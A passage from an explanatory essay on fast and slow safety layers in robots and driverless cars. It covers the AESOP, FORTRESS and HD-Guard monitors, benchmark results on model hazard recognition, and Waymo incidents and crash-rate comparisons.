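3. It calculates the anomaly score s = −max (eᵢ·e)/(|eᵢ||e|). The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match, so the score rises as the closest match gets worse.
4. If the score exceeds a threshold, the robot raises an alarm.

Engineers set the threshold by scoring each stored scene against all the others and taking the value that, say, 95% of the scores do not exceed. If 95% of the stored scenes have a closest match of at least 0.90, the threshold is −0.90. A new scene whose closest match is 0.82 scores −0.82, which exceeds the threshold and triggers an alarm.

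This method needs no examples of danger, but it flags about 5% of ordinary scenes. At ten checks a second, that is one flag every two seconds on average. For a real drone, Sinha and colleagues instead chose a threshold that caught at least 90% of the anomalies in a set of test images.

An alarm means only that the scene is unfamiliar. A large language model then reads a description of the scene and decides whether the robot should continue or take one of several fallbacks, such as landing in a field. AESOP assumes that the model takes at most K time steps to decide.

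The planner has to make sure that the fallbacks are still possible after K steps. At every step it calculates one path to the goal and one to each fallback it can keep open, under two conditions:

- All the paths begin with the same command, so the robot can move towards its goal without losing these fallbacks.
- The fallback paths stay identical for the first K steps and separate only afterwards, so the robot can start on them before it knows which one the model will choose.

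After an alarm, the planner reduces K by one at each step and continues towards the goal only as far as the fallbacks allow. In practice, the robot usually slows down. When the reasoning model's answer arrives, the robot takes the chosen fallback or returns to its normal route.

Suppose the corridor robot is travelling at 1 m/s, cannot reverse, and can wait safely in an alcove 3 m ahead or a side room 6 m ahead. If the reasoning model takes 4 s to answer, the robot will pass the alcove at full speed one second before the answer arrives. If the robot instead brakes at 1 m/s² to half speed, it covers only 2.1 m in that time and can still use either place.

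Sinha and colleagues proved that the robot stays within its physical limits and reaches the chosen fallback within T + 1 steps of the alarm, where T is the number of steps the planner looks ahead. The proof assumes that at least one fallback is within reach at the start, that the robot moves as its motion model predicts, that it can stay safely at each fallback, and that the reasoning model's answer arrives within K steps. It does not show that the reasoning model chose a good fallback. The planner also does not account for the unfamiliar object, so the robot needs a separate stop rule to avoid, for example, a flock of birds on the shared part of the paths.

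### How AESOP performed

On a small computer suitable for a drone, the object detector took 25 ms and the embedding model 28 ms. Together, these times allow 18.8 checks a second, close to the advertised 20 Hz. The whole control loop ran at about 10 Hz. GPT-4, queried over the internet and reasoning step by step, took 18.9 s for one answer.

The main test was 500 simulated drone flights in which a dangerous anomaly appeared at a random moment and the language model had up to 1.5 s to answer.

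| Planner | Flights that reached the chosen fallback |
| --- | --- |
| AESOP | 100% |
| Keeps fallbacks open but ignores the model's delay | 23% |
| Looks for a path only after the model has answered | 15% |

The 100% success rate follows from the proof, since the simulated delay never exceeded the limit. A flight also counted as a success even if the model picked a poor fallback. The other planners' low success rates are more informative because they show how quickly a moving drone loses fallback options while it waits for the model.

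The researchers then tasked a real drone, limited to 1 m/s, with landing on a red box. When another drone occupied that box, the first drone landed on a blue one instead, and when both boxes were occupied, it hovered in a holding zone. It also slowed down when it encountered an unfamiliar keyboard on the floor, until the model classified the object as harmless. These flights are demonstrations and do not give a failure rate.

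To choose K for the real drone, Sinha and colleagues timed 500 queries to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The answers took 3.1 s on average and 95% arrived within 4.3 s, so they set K to 4.3 s. About one answer in 20 should therefore arrive too late for the guarantee to hold. None did in the flights, and the researchers did not specify how the robot should choose a fallback after a timeout. Engineers could set a default, such as hovering.

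The speed and the best accuracy come from different embedding models. In simulated driving scenes, the small model used on the drone reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on ordinary and on anomalous scenes) of 82%, and it did worse when scenes contained more objects. A model 64 times larger reached 95% but took 320 ms per check. Both accuracy figures assume a perfect list of the objects in view. With the real object detector's output, the larger model was right about 70% of the time.

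The slow model made mistakes too. In a test with written air-taxi scenes, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose a fallback for 82% of the dangerous anomalies and 28% of the harmless ones. GPT-4 did better, at 89% and 10%, but a drone flying at 1 m/s would cover 19 m before GPT-4 produced a response. Current models are more capable, and AESOP can use any of them if engineers can reliably limit the delay.

### FORTRESS: doing the slow reasoning in advance

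AESOP's engineers defined the fallback locations by hand, which is impractical in a city where the robot has never been. FORTRESS finds them during normal operation. Ganai, Sinha and colleagues describe it in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025). The slow preparation has three steps:

1. Engineers describe a type of fallback, such as "empty flat roofs". A vision-language model marks suitable spots in a camera image, and a depth sensor supplies their positions.
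2. A reasoning model lists what could go wrong in the area, such as "near human" or "high temperature".
3. For each hazard on the list, the software sets a threshold for how closely a scene may resemble it. The distance between a scene and a hazard is one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Most known safe scenes, say 95%, must lie beyond the threshold.

After a separate monitor raises the alarm, FORTRESS describes what is near each point of a possible path, rejects points too close to any listed hazard, and plans a path to a stored location. If it finds no safe path, it tries another location.

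Suppose the hazard is "worker injury" and the threshold is 0.40. A ladder at a distance of 0.45 counts as safe, while a person on a ladder, at 0.30, counts as unsafe. These numbers are invented, but the software did tell the two scenes apart in data from ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in a room under construction where the robot had never recorded an accident.

Code-as-Monitor, described in the survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, also prepares its checks in advance. An AI model writes each safety condition as a short program. The program can then halt the robot without calling the model again, but it misses failures in which nothing visibly moves.

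Ganai and colleagues compared using stored hazards with asking a large model directly whether each scene was safe. The table gives balanced accuracy on two sets of written scenes and on the ANYmal data.

| Method | Boat scenes | Road scenes | ANYmal robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI embeddings | 97% | 89% | 73% |
| FORTRESS with Qwen2 embeddings | 72% | 78% | 90% |
| FORTRESS with OpenAI embeddings | 81% | 90% | 66% |
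| Asking GPT-4o | 76% | 61% | 64% |
| Asking o3-mini | 83% | 83% | 87% |
| Asking o4-mini | 76% | 86% | 85% |

FORTRESS has the best result in each column, but with a different embedding model each time. An engineer who chose Voyage AI because of the boat scenes would have got 73% on the real robot, well below o3-mini's 87%. The results therefore don't establish that checking against stored hazards is more accurate in general. The gain in speed is clearer. A stored check took 0.011 s, while the large models took 0.5 to 3.2 s.

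Before an alarm, FORTRESS took about 6 s to find the landing spots, 4 to 16 s to list the hazards, and 4 to 5 s to set the thresholds. After the alarm, it still took 1.28 s on average to plan a path. A drone flying at 2.5 m/s, the average speed in one of AESOP's simulations, would travel 3.2 m in that time. AESOP's planner needed only 0.023 s per step because it already had paths to its fallbacks. A combined design could use a slow model to find the fallback locations, as FORTRESS does, and keep them within reach, as AESOP does.

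In a simulated city, FORTRESS planned a safe landing on a roof in more than 90% of cases. In the rest, people or other hazards occupied every roof. A planner based on AESOP avoided only physical obstacles and chose paths close to a fire engine and a rooftop party. Another planner kept 4 m away from every object and often found no path. Ganai and colleagues had adapted both of these planners for a task neither was designed for, so the comparison mainly shows the value of telling dangerous objects from harmless ones. A test of FORTRESS on a real drone also confirmed that the quick steps work on a small computer.

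Stored results go out of date, since a roof that was empty when the model marked it may have people on it a minute later. FORTRESS therefore keeps checking for objects during the flight and can change its destination. In one simulation, a skydiver and a falling box blocked a landing site on the ground, and the robot switched to a building. This works only if the object detector recognises the new hazard and the list contains something similar. The software also keeps a fixed distance from each kind of hazard, so it cannot allow for a spreading fire.

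### HD-Guard: two models watching at once

Pu and colleagues designed HD-Guard for household robots and tested it on HomeSafe-Bench, their set of 438 videos. The quick model, called FastBrain, has 9 billion parameters, about 80 times as many as the embedding model on AESOP's drone. It gives each camera image one of three labels:

- Green means that the robot is standing still or moving through free space. The camera then takes one image a second.
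- Yellow means possible danger. The camera takes five images a second, and a larger model, SlowBrain, starts to analyse the scene.
- Red means that a collision is less than half a second away, or that something is already burning, spilling or breaking. The robot stops.

FastBrain keeps checking new images while SlowBrain works. The robot stops if FastBrain reports red or SlowBrain reports danger, so SlowBrain cannot cancel a stop. The instructions for yellow include any moment when the robot is holding something or is within 50 cm of an object, so a robot doing housework would trigger SlowBrain most of the time.

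This "or" rule reduces missed hazards but adds false stops. Suppose one model misses 30% of hazards and wrongly stops the robot in 5% of harmless scenes, while the other misses 20% and wrongly stops it in 10%. If both check every scene and their errors are independent, together they miss 6% of hazards but wrongly stop the robot in 14.5% of harmless scenes. HD-Guard would miss more than 6%, because SlowBrain never checks a scene that FastBrain labels green.

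*ReactVAU* (2026), a system that detects unusual events in video, runs a slower model when the quick model's score passes a threshold. It confirms the event only if a weighted average of the two models' scores is high enough. This can remove false alarms, but every alarm has to wait for the slower model, so the "or" rule is better for a robot about to hit someone.

HD-Guard took 3.10 s on average to respond, almost the same as FastBrain alone, while a single large model took 6.25 s. SlowBrain took between 3 and 7 s in the published examples.

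Pu and colleagues report that HD-Guard warned too early in 25% of the videos and missed the hazard in 32%, counting warnings that came after the harm as misses. It gave a warning in 86.5% of the videos and no warning in the other 13.5%, so the remaining misses were late warnings.

| Time of the warning | Share of videos |
| --- | --- |
| Before the robot visibly moved towards the danger | 25% |
| In time for the robot to intervene | 15% |
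| Later, but before the harm | 28% |
| After the harm | 19% |
| No warning | 13% |

On the benchmark's overall scale, where 100 means every warning came at the right time, HD-Guard scored 25 and FastBrain alone scored 18. One other model, InternVL3.5-8B, scored 28, but it warned too early in 54% of the videos. Pu and colleagues argue that HD-Guard's delay matters less because its warnings come 2.39 s early on average. That average gives their argument little support, because an early warning in one video cannot make up for a late one in another.

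A slow answer can be good enough when harm takes time to develop. In one published video, a robot puts a sealed plastic container into a microwave oven. GPT-5.1 classified this as safe. SlowBrain detected the risk of an explosion and stopped the robot after 5.8 s, nearly 2 s past the benchmark's threshold for very likely harm. Heating takes time, so the stop could still have prevented the accident.

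In another video, a robot watering a plant spilled water near a radio. FastBrain reported red 0.27 s before the water reached the radio, but delays elsewhere in the system added 1.56 s before the robot stopped. SlowBrain finished about four seconds after that and classified the scene as safe.

### What "fast" means in these systems

The fastest quick detector in these monitors is several thousand times faster than the slowest. The table also includes *ReAP* (2026), a small learned model that detects when a robot is about to fail at its task.

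| Quick part | Time |
| --- | --- |
| Threshold check in Škerlj and Haddadin's robot arm | 1 ms |
| ReAP's failure detector | 10 ms |
| FORTRESS's check of one scene against its stored hazards | 11 ms |
| AESOP's anomaly check | 53 ms |
| Ding and colleagues' stop signal, from light curtain to robot | 65–120 ms |
| HD-Guard's average response | 3,100 ms |

AESOP's check only detects that a scene is unfamiliar, while the light curtain's signal triggers a stop. Even so, HD-Guard's response is at least 25 times slower than the light curtain's, so both HD-Guard layers are slow by the standards of a stop rule.

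Designs for driverless cars have similar delays. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes a vision-language model that looks for unusual hazards once or twice a second. In its video tests, the model received five images taken one second apart. A hazard that appears just after an image is taken can go unseen for almost a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 m. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that the collision a monitor is supposed to prevent may happen while the monitor is still making its diagnosis.

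Slow models like these can still be useful if a faster mechanism can act while they run. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) argues that the fast layer needs enough information to respond correctly before the slow reasoning finishes. FORTRESS provides that information by storing hazards in advance. In HD-Guard, SlowBrain sends only a verdict at the end, so FastBrain gets no information from it in the meantime.

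Ding and colleagues' humanoid has its own lidar-based obstacle stop, but they left it out of the safety case because nobody had established how reliable it is. The certified stop depends on the light curtain. An AI monitor could be used in the same way as the lidar stop, preventing some accidents without any safety calculation relying on it.

### Too many warnings, or too few

HomeSafe-Bench has no harmless videos, but premature warnings in its tests suggest that these monitors would often stop a robot during ordinary housework. HD-Guard warned too early in 25% of the videos, GPT-5.1 in 38% and Claude Opus 4.1 in 67%. If HD-Guard also warned in 25% of ten-second stretches of harmless work, the robot would stop about every 40 seconds. Over-warning also occurs outside the home. General-purpose models flagged more rule violations than experts did in a set of construction-site images, according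 to *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026).

*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) found that models rarely recognised a situation that was already unsafe, but several gave a warning before a large share of the unsafe events. Such early warnings can be valuable and suit a slow layer. However, a model that warned constantly would also warn before every event, so how often a model warns in harmless situations matters just as much.

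Some models have the opposite problem and call for braking too rarely. In driving tests for *MoRAL* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters and no special training called for emergency braking in only 11% of the cases that required it. A compact model trained on driving data recognised 48% of those cases, but it tended to choose stronger reactions than necessary.

*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) tested three models on 60 pairs of images, each with a safe and an unsafe version. The models correctly answered a question about what the images showed for 48 to 51 pairs, but gave the right safety verdicts for only 15 to 28, so better cameras would not fix most of these errors. The models' internal probabilities still ranked safe and unsafe images fairly well, so some of the errors probably come from a badly chosen threshold, which is easier to correct than poor recognition.

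The newest models recognise most household hazards when someone asks about them. Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Jump In*, tested twelve models in a simulator on 91 dangerous tasks, such as closing a microwave door with a cat in the way. None of the tasks could be completed safely, so the robot should have refused. The models first judged whether each instruction was risky, then controlled a robot arm given the same instruction.

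| Model | Called the task risky when asked | Refused because of the danger | Caused harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88% | 72% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93% | 72% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 59% | 31% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 57% | 39% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 96% | 13% | 63% |

In the remaining cases, the robot failed at the task for other reasons. Of the five models, GPT-6 Luna had the largest gap between judgement and behaviour, and it is one of the cheaper, faster models that a robot maker is more likely to use. Across all twelve models, the written comments in about half of the harmful cases never mentioned the victim or the hazard. A reminder that the people and animals in the images were living beings reduced harm from 37% to 30% of cases.

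Models trained specifically to turn images into robot movements did no better at avoiding danger. Eight of them almost never refrained from acting, and they caused less harm mainly because they were bad at the tasks. *Beyond Behaviour* (2026) tested three newer models of this kind on videos of developing accidents, including 306 from HomeSafe-Bench. On those 306, two of the three models usually responded first by moving towards the danger.

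These results favour a separate monitor that answers only one question, since a model controlling the robot often misses hazards it could otherwise recognise. However, Chang and colleagues asked the direct question only about dangerous tasks. A model that called every task risky would have scored 100%, so a robot maker would also have to test the monitor on harmless tasks.

The best time to consult the slow reasoning model is before the robot starts to move. In Chang and colleagues' tests, 88% of the justified refusals came at that point, when a delay of a few seconds does little harm and nothing has to brake. A check at the start would miss a cat that walks up to the microwave while the door is closing, so the robot would still need a fast stop rule.

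## How driverless cars have performed among people

Automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars shows what a fast layer can do by itself, since a human driver chooses the speed and route. Millions of cars have it. The largest study of its effect comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which eleven carmakers share data with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

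For PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), the non-profit MITRE matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles from nine manufacturers with 21.2 million crashes that police in 16 states reported between 2016 and 2023. It found 7.7 million vehicles that had been in a crash, of which 2.1 million were relevant to the features under study.

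The study compares the number of crashes a feature should prevent with the number of control crashes, which the feature should not affect. This largely cancels out differences in how far people drive. For example, if cars without automatic braking run into the car in front 100 times for every 100 control crashes, and cars with it do so 51 times, the reduction is 49%, which is what PARTS found across all models.

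| Crashes | Reduction in cars with automatic braking |
| --- | --- |
| Running into the vehicle in front, all model years | 49% |
| The same, model years 2015–2017 | 46% |
| The same, model years 2021–2023 | 52% |
| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other non-motorist head-on | 9% |

These figures probably understate the benefit of automatic braking. MITRE knew whether a car was built with the feature, but not whether the driver had switched it off. The study also counted only crashes avoided, so a car that slowed from 50 to 10 km/h before impact counted the same as one that never braked. A later analysis, PARTS's *Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury*, found nearly 60% fewer rear-end crashes with injuries in the 2021–2023 models, which is consistent with braking also making the remaining crashes milder.

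The effect on pedestrian crashes is much smaller, probably in part because a pedestrian can appear with little warning, while a car ahead is large and usually in view for many seconds. In the earlier examples, a car at 50 km/h had to trigger its brakes 1.07 s before impact, but a person beside a parked van needed only 0.63 s to reach the car's path. If the car was about to pass the van, even a perfect detector would have been too late, and only a lower speed would have helped.

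NHTSA's record of false braking consists largely of drivers' complaints. In February 2022 the agency opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla cars after receiving 354 complaints in nine months that the cars braked without reason at highway speed while driver assistance was on. That month it also began investigating 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints about needless automatic braking, six of which alleged a collision with minor injuries. It widened the Honda investigation to about 3 million cars in 2024.

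That is one complaint for every 1,200 Teslas and every 6,100 Hondas, but most drivers whose cars brake needlessly never complain to a regulator. Nobody can calculate false stops per mile from such counts. The PARTS figures don't measure false stops either, because the 49% refers to cars that ran into the one in front. If a car brakes for nothing and the driver behind hits it, that figure doesn't cover the car that braked.

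A driverless car has no human driver to supply the slow layer, so its software and remote staff have to judge how careful to be. Four cases involving Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, show how those judgments have turned out.

### The child in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi struck a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The taxi had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned into a side street, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the tall Chevrolet Suburban ahead of it. The taxi, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell,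 then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

The fast layer seems to have worked well. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to less than 6 mph before hitting her. It adds that, according to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

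Waymo did not name the model, but its published one is NIEON, which represents a driver who is not impaired and has eyes on the conflict. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* that the NIEON driver behaves as the automated car did until the conflict begins. If Waymo used NIEON here, the simulated human also arrived at 17 mph. The comparison would then test only the reaction, not whether 17 mph was a sensible speed beside a queue of parents dropping off children.

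We can estimate some details missing from the comparison with basic mechanics. If both drivers brake at 7 m/s², the difference between 6 and 14 mph corresponds to braking about 0.3 s sooner. The table also assumes a latency of 0.2 s for the car and 0.5 s for the human, which puts the girl about 5.1 m away when she came into view.

| Driver | Approach speed | Speed at impact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo car | 17 mph | 6 mph |
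| Attentive human | 17 mph | 14 mph |
| Attentive human | 15 mph | 10 mph |
| Attentive human | 12 mph | Stops about 0.4 m short |
| Waymo car | 15 mph | Stops about 0.6 m short |

The last row hardly depends on the assumed values. Under steady braking, the distance a car needs to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 289 − 36 = 253 units of distance, and stopping from 15 mph takes 225, so the same car with the same reaction would have stopped in time from 15 mph. This result is rough because the reported speeds of 17 and 6 mph are approximate and real brakes take a moment to build up force. Even if the car had stopped, the girl might have run into it.

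The school zone, which had a 15 mph limit, ended about 40 feet (12 m) before the crash site, but children also cross beyond such zones. The limit where she crossed was 25 mph, and the taxi was well below it. The slow layer may already have been holding the car's speed down as a precaution, or the car may still have been accelerating after the turn.

Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon researcher who reconstructed the Cruise collision, said in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off and avoided the panic stop, or taken another route. He pointed out that young drivers react faster than old ones but have far worse safety records. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, asked Waymo to release the video and show what the girl was doing before she emerged from behind the car.

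NHTSA opened its investigation on 28 January to examine whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby (*ODI Resume*, 2026). The agency then asked Waymo how its cars identify school zones, choose a speed there and detect groups of children. The public copy of Waymo's response includes these questions but not the answers, so outsiders can't check whether the car had a special setting for drop-off time. NHTSA has not announced a finding, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

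After the impact, the taxi stayed where it was. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. The Cruise taxi in 2023, by contrast, set off again at once with a pedestrian underneath.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car may request confirmation of its choice from a remote assistant, and so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited in the road for an answer and added to traffic jams.

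According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, a remote assistant advises the car on the safest action, and the car normally follows that advice. The assistant does not steer the car. In effect, remote assistants are a human part of the slow layer, and all the cars share a small number of them.

Because the cars share assistants, the delay rises abruptly once requests arrive faster than the assistants can answer them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 300 cars are driving in the dark district, each moving car asks for help once an hour, and each request takes an assistant one minute. Six assistants can answer 360 requests an hour, so few cars wait long. With four assistants, who can answer only 240, the number of waiting cars grows until 60 are standing in the street for about a quarter of an hour each and 240 are still moving. A service can run for years with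 four assistants if requests are usually rare and independent, because the shortage appears only when one event affects every car at once.

The fast layer could not have prevented this, since the cars had no trouble stopping. The problem was a cautious rule that worked for one car at an unusual junction but failed when hundreds of cars applied it at once. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, said the city had heard of Waymo cars blocking emergency vehicles, and that he had called the company's chief executive to get the cars off the road. Waymo paused the service on Saturday evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon. Tow-truck operators said they had spent hours removing cars.

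At first, several experts suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. Waymo later blamed the backlog, though failed connections could have contributed. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith suggests a third possible cause, a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an assistant who answered requests in order of arrival might free a car that had nowhere to go. He describes these explanations as speculation.

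Smith's firmer objection is that the usual definition of a minimal risk condition sets no minimum level of safety for the stopped car. A car that pauses in a live lane while it waits for advice may therefore meet the definition, although a human driver would have moved on or pulled over. Smith says such a car arguably belongs in a lower class of automation that still depends on a person.

Waymo said that it had introduced the confirmation requests early on as a precaution and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. It would give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively", and it promised to plan more closely with the city. Fewer requests should shorten the queue, but the cars would have to make more decisions correctly without help. A time limit on waiting could also help. After 30 s without an answer, for example, the car could use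 its ordinary four-way-stop rule if the junction is clear, or leave the traffic lane.

California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the taxi service, said it was looking into the stoppages. Koopman called the episode a preview of what would happen in an earthquake and suggested that Waymo invite city officials to disaster drills. Cummings said the event was not unusual, because California loses power so often.

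### Stopped school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be about to cross. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars began driving on too early after stopping for such buses.

The company explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its filing with the regulator, NHTSA. The software has a rule against obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. The rule did no harm until a release in August changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, wrong predictions sometimes led the software to treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off to make room.

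This was a failure of the slow layer. The car's path may have been clear when it set off, in which case a stop rule would not have been triggered. Waymo pointed out that its sensors worked fully as the cars passed the buses and that no collision occurred. But even a working fast layer offers limited protection in this situation, because the bus hides children just as a parked van does. In one Austin incident, a car drove on while a student was crossing, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal.

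Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025, so that they now prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over making room. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations. It declared a recall in December but refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported.

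The passing continued, and in at least one case the reason was different. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes what happened in Austin on 12 January:

1. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming bus that was picking up students, with red lights strobing and both stop arms out.
2. The car asked a remote assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
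3. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No".
4. The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

The car had been right to stop, but the person who could have confirmed this gave it permission to leave. Remote help acted here as a slow layer that was allowed to loosen a safety setting without an independent check. Under the remedy discussed earlier for loosening requests, the car would act on a "No" only if its own detector also found no flashing lights or extended arm. That would not help if the detector was the reason the car asked. In that case the safer default is to wait until the bus has left, because a wrong "No" may kill someone, while a wrong "Yes" only delays the car by a minute.

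A Senate inquiry has since raised concerns about how driverless-car companies use remote operators, the trade magazine School Bus Fleet reported. The NTSB is also investigating another incident, on 25 March, in which a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus in Austin, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo cars. Most of the school bus incidents the agency had identified took place after the software fix was complete, so it will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the agency keeps the total confidential. Austin's school district has documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's schools have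 documented six.

The fix may still have reduced how often the incidents happened, even if most of them came after it. Waymo dates the first incident to 22 September 2025, eight weeks before the fix was complete. By the end of May 2026, there had been about 24 more weeks of school. At an unchanged weekly rate, three quarters of the incidents would have come after the fix. If just over half did, the weekly rate fell by roughly two thirds. Changes in the number of cars on the road would shift these figures, but no plausible adjustment would show that the fix ended the incidents.

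Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour considerably and had received no citation over a school bus since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but schools were closed for much of the summer, and a citation requires a camera or a witness. In January, the company's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*). He may be right, since five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January. But nobody outside the company can make the comparison, because the recall report mentions that Waymo's safety board reviewed how often human drivers do this but does not give the rates.

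The recall query remains open and is not a finding against the company. The NTSB's investigation, which began in January 2026, is also unfinished. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

### Freeway construction zones

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs announcing closed ramps and entered construction zones on the freeway, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received information about planned closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and into lanes with active construction. The company restricted freeway driving again and decided on a recall in June.

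NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 cars, gives two causes. The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and it sometimes prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards. The second cause resembles the school-bus fault because in both cases a sensible rule for the danger in front of the car was overridden by another sensible rule.

The first fix, better information about planned closures, addressed the Phoenix events, where the closures had been planned, but it was too narrow. A month later, other cars drove between the cones into construction lanes. In 2024, NHTSA had already listed driving into construction zones among the incidents in an earlier investigation of Waymo's software.

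The final remedy improves recognition, gives construction zones more weight, and makes the car slow down when it detects that it *may* be in one. The last change lets the slow layer act on weak evidence. With a latency of 0.2 s and a deceleration of 7 m/s², a car needs about 66 m to stop from 65 mph and 21 m from 35 mph. If a worker steps out 30 m ahead, the stop rule can prevent a collision only at the lower speed.

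Waymo also made it easier for remote assistants to help a car that has entered such a zone, but this will be useful only if enough assistants are free. The company began resuming freeway trips on 25 June, and all its driverless cars had the new software four days later. The recall report mentions no collision.

### What crash rates can show

Four cases are too few to show whether the cars are safer than people overall, so researchers compare crash rates. In 2025, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed study in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It compares crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles in four cities with estimates for human drivers in the same areas.

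| Crashes | Waymo compared with human drivers |
| --- | --- |
| With injury to a pedestrian | 92% fewer |
| With injury to a cyclist | 82% fewer |
| With injury to a motorcyclist | 82% fewer |
| With a suspected serious injury or death | 85% fewer |

These differences are too large to dismiss as luck, and they are a strong reason not to judge the cars by their worst incidents. However, the comparison comes from the company's own researchers, and the human rates include a correction for unreported minor crashes. That correction matters less for serious injuries, where the difference is about as large. Very light collisions can't be compared, because Waymo reports the share of its collisions that changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph, but no comparable human figure exists.

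A crash rate cannot reveal which layer deserves the credit. Scanlon and colleagues divide safety into avoiding conflicts and avoiding a collision once a conflict has begun, which roughly matches the work of the slow and fast layers. The crash rate is the product of the two:

crashes per mile = conflicts per mile × share of conflicts that end in a crash

Suppose human drivers have ten conflicts with pedestrians per million miles and hit someone in 10% of them, causing one crash. A car with quicker reactions might have the same ten conflicts but hit someone in only 2% of them. A more careful car might have two conflicts and hit someone in 10% of them. Both cars would have 0.2 crashes per million miles, 80% fewer than human drivers. However, the quicker car would still frighten as many pedestrians as human drivers do, and the more careful car would be no better than a person at avoiding a crash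 once a conflict began.

Scanlon and colleagues separately tested how the software reacts once a conflict has begun. They simulated 16 conflicts based on real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the collisions, and the NIEON model of an ideally attentive human prevented 10. The software removed 93% of the risk of serious injury and the model 84%. A difference of two crashes is small, but the software also did better on injury risk in every conflict, and NIEON is a demanding standard because no real driver is always attentive. Waymo (2026) has since introduced another reference model, ReD, which is also meant for judging how a driver responds to a conflict and can assess thousands of scenarios automatically. No such test has been published of how often the car gets into conflicts that a careful driver would have avoided.

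Averages can also hide high crash rates at particular places and times. If one mile in a thousand passes a school at drop-off time, and the cars had ten times their average crash rate there, the overall rate would rise by less than 1%. A fleet could therefore have an excellent overall crash rate and still need to slow down outside schools. Injury crash totals also leave out impact speed, so the Santa Monica collision counts as one injury crash whether the car hit the girl at 6 mph or 14 mph.

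Such a table would barely reflect the school-bus incidents in Waymo's recall report or the blackout jams, because a crash rate includes only crashes. It would omit an ambulance delayed by a row of stationary taxis, and the risk to a child who happened not to step out from behind the bus.

The data also become outdated quickly. The 56.7 million miles ended in January 2025, before all four cases and before Waymo offered freeway trips to the public. The school-bus fault came from a single software release, and a rate averaged over several years can't predict a fault in the next one. A single problem can affect more cars in a larger fleet, since every car receives the same software and may call on the same remote staff.

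Deaths are rarer still, at about 1.26 per 100 million miles in American traffic, so ordinary driving over the distance in the study would have produced about 0.7 deaths. A fleet no safer than average could easily have had no deaths, or one.

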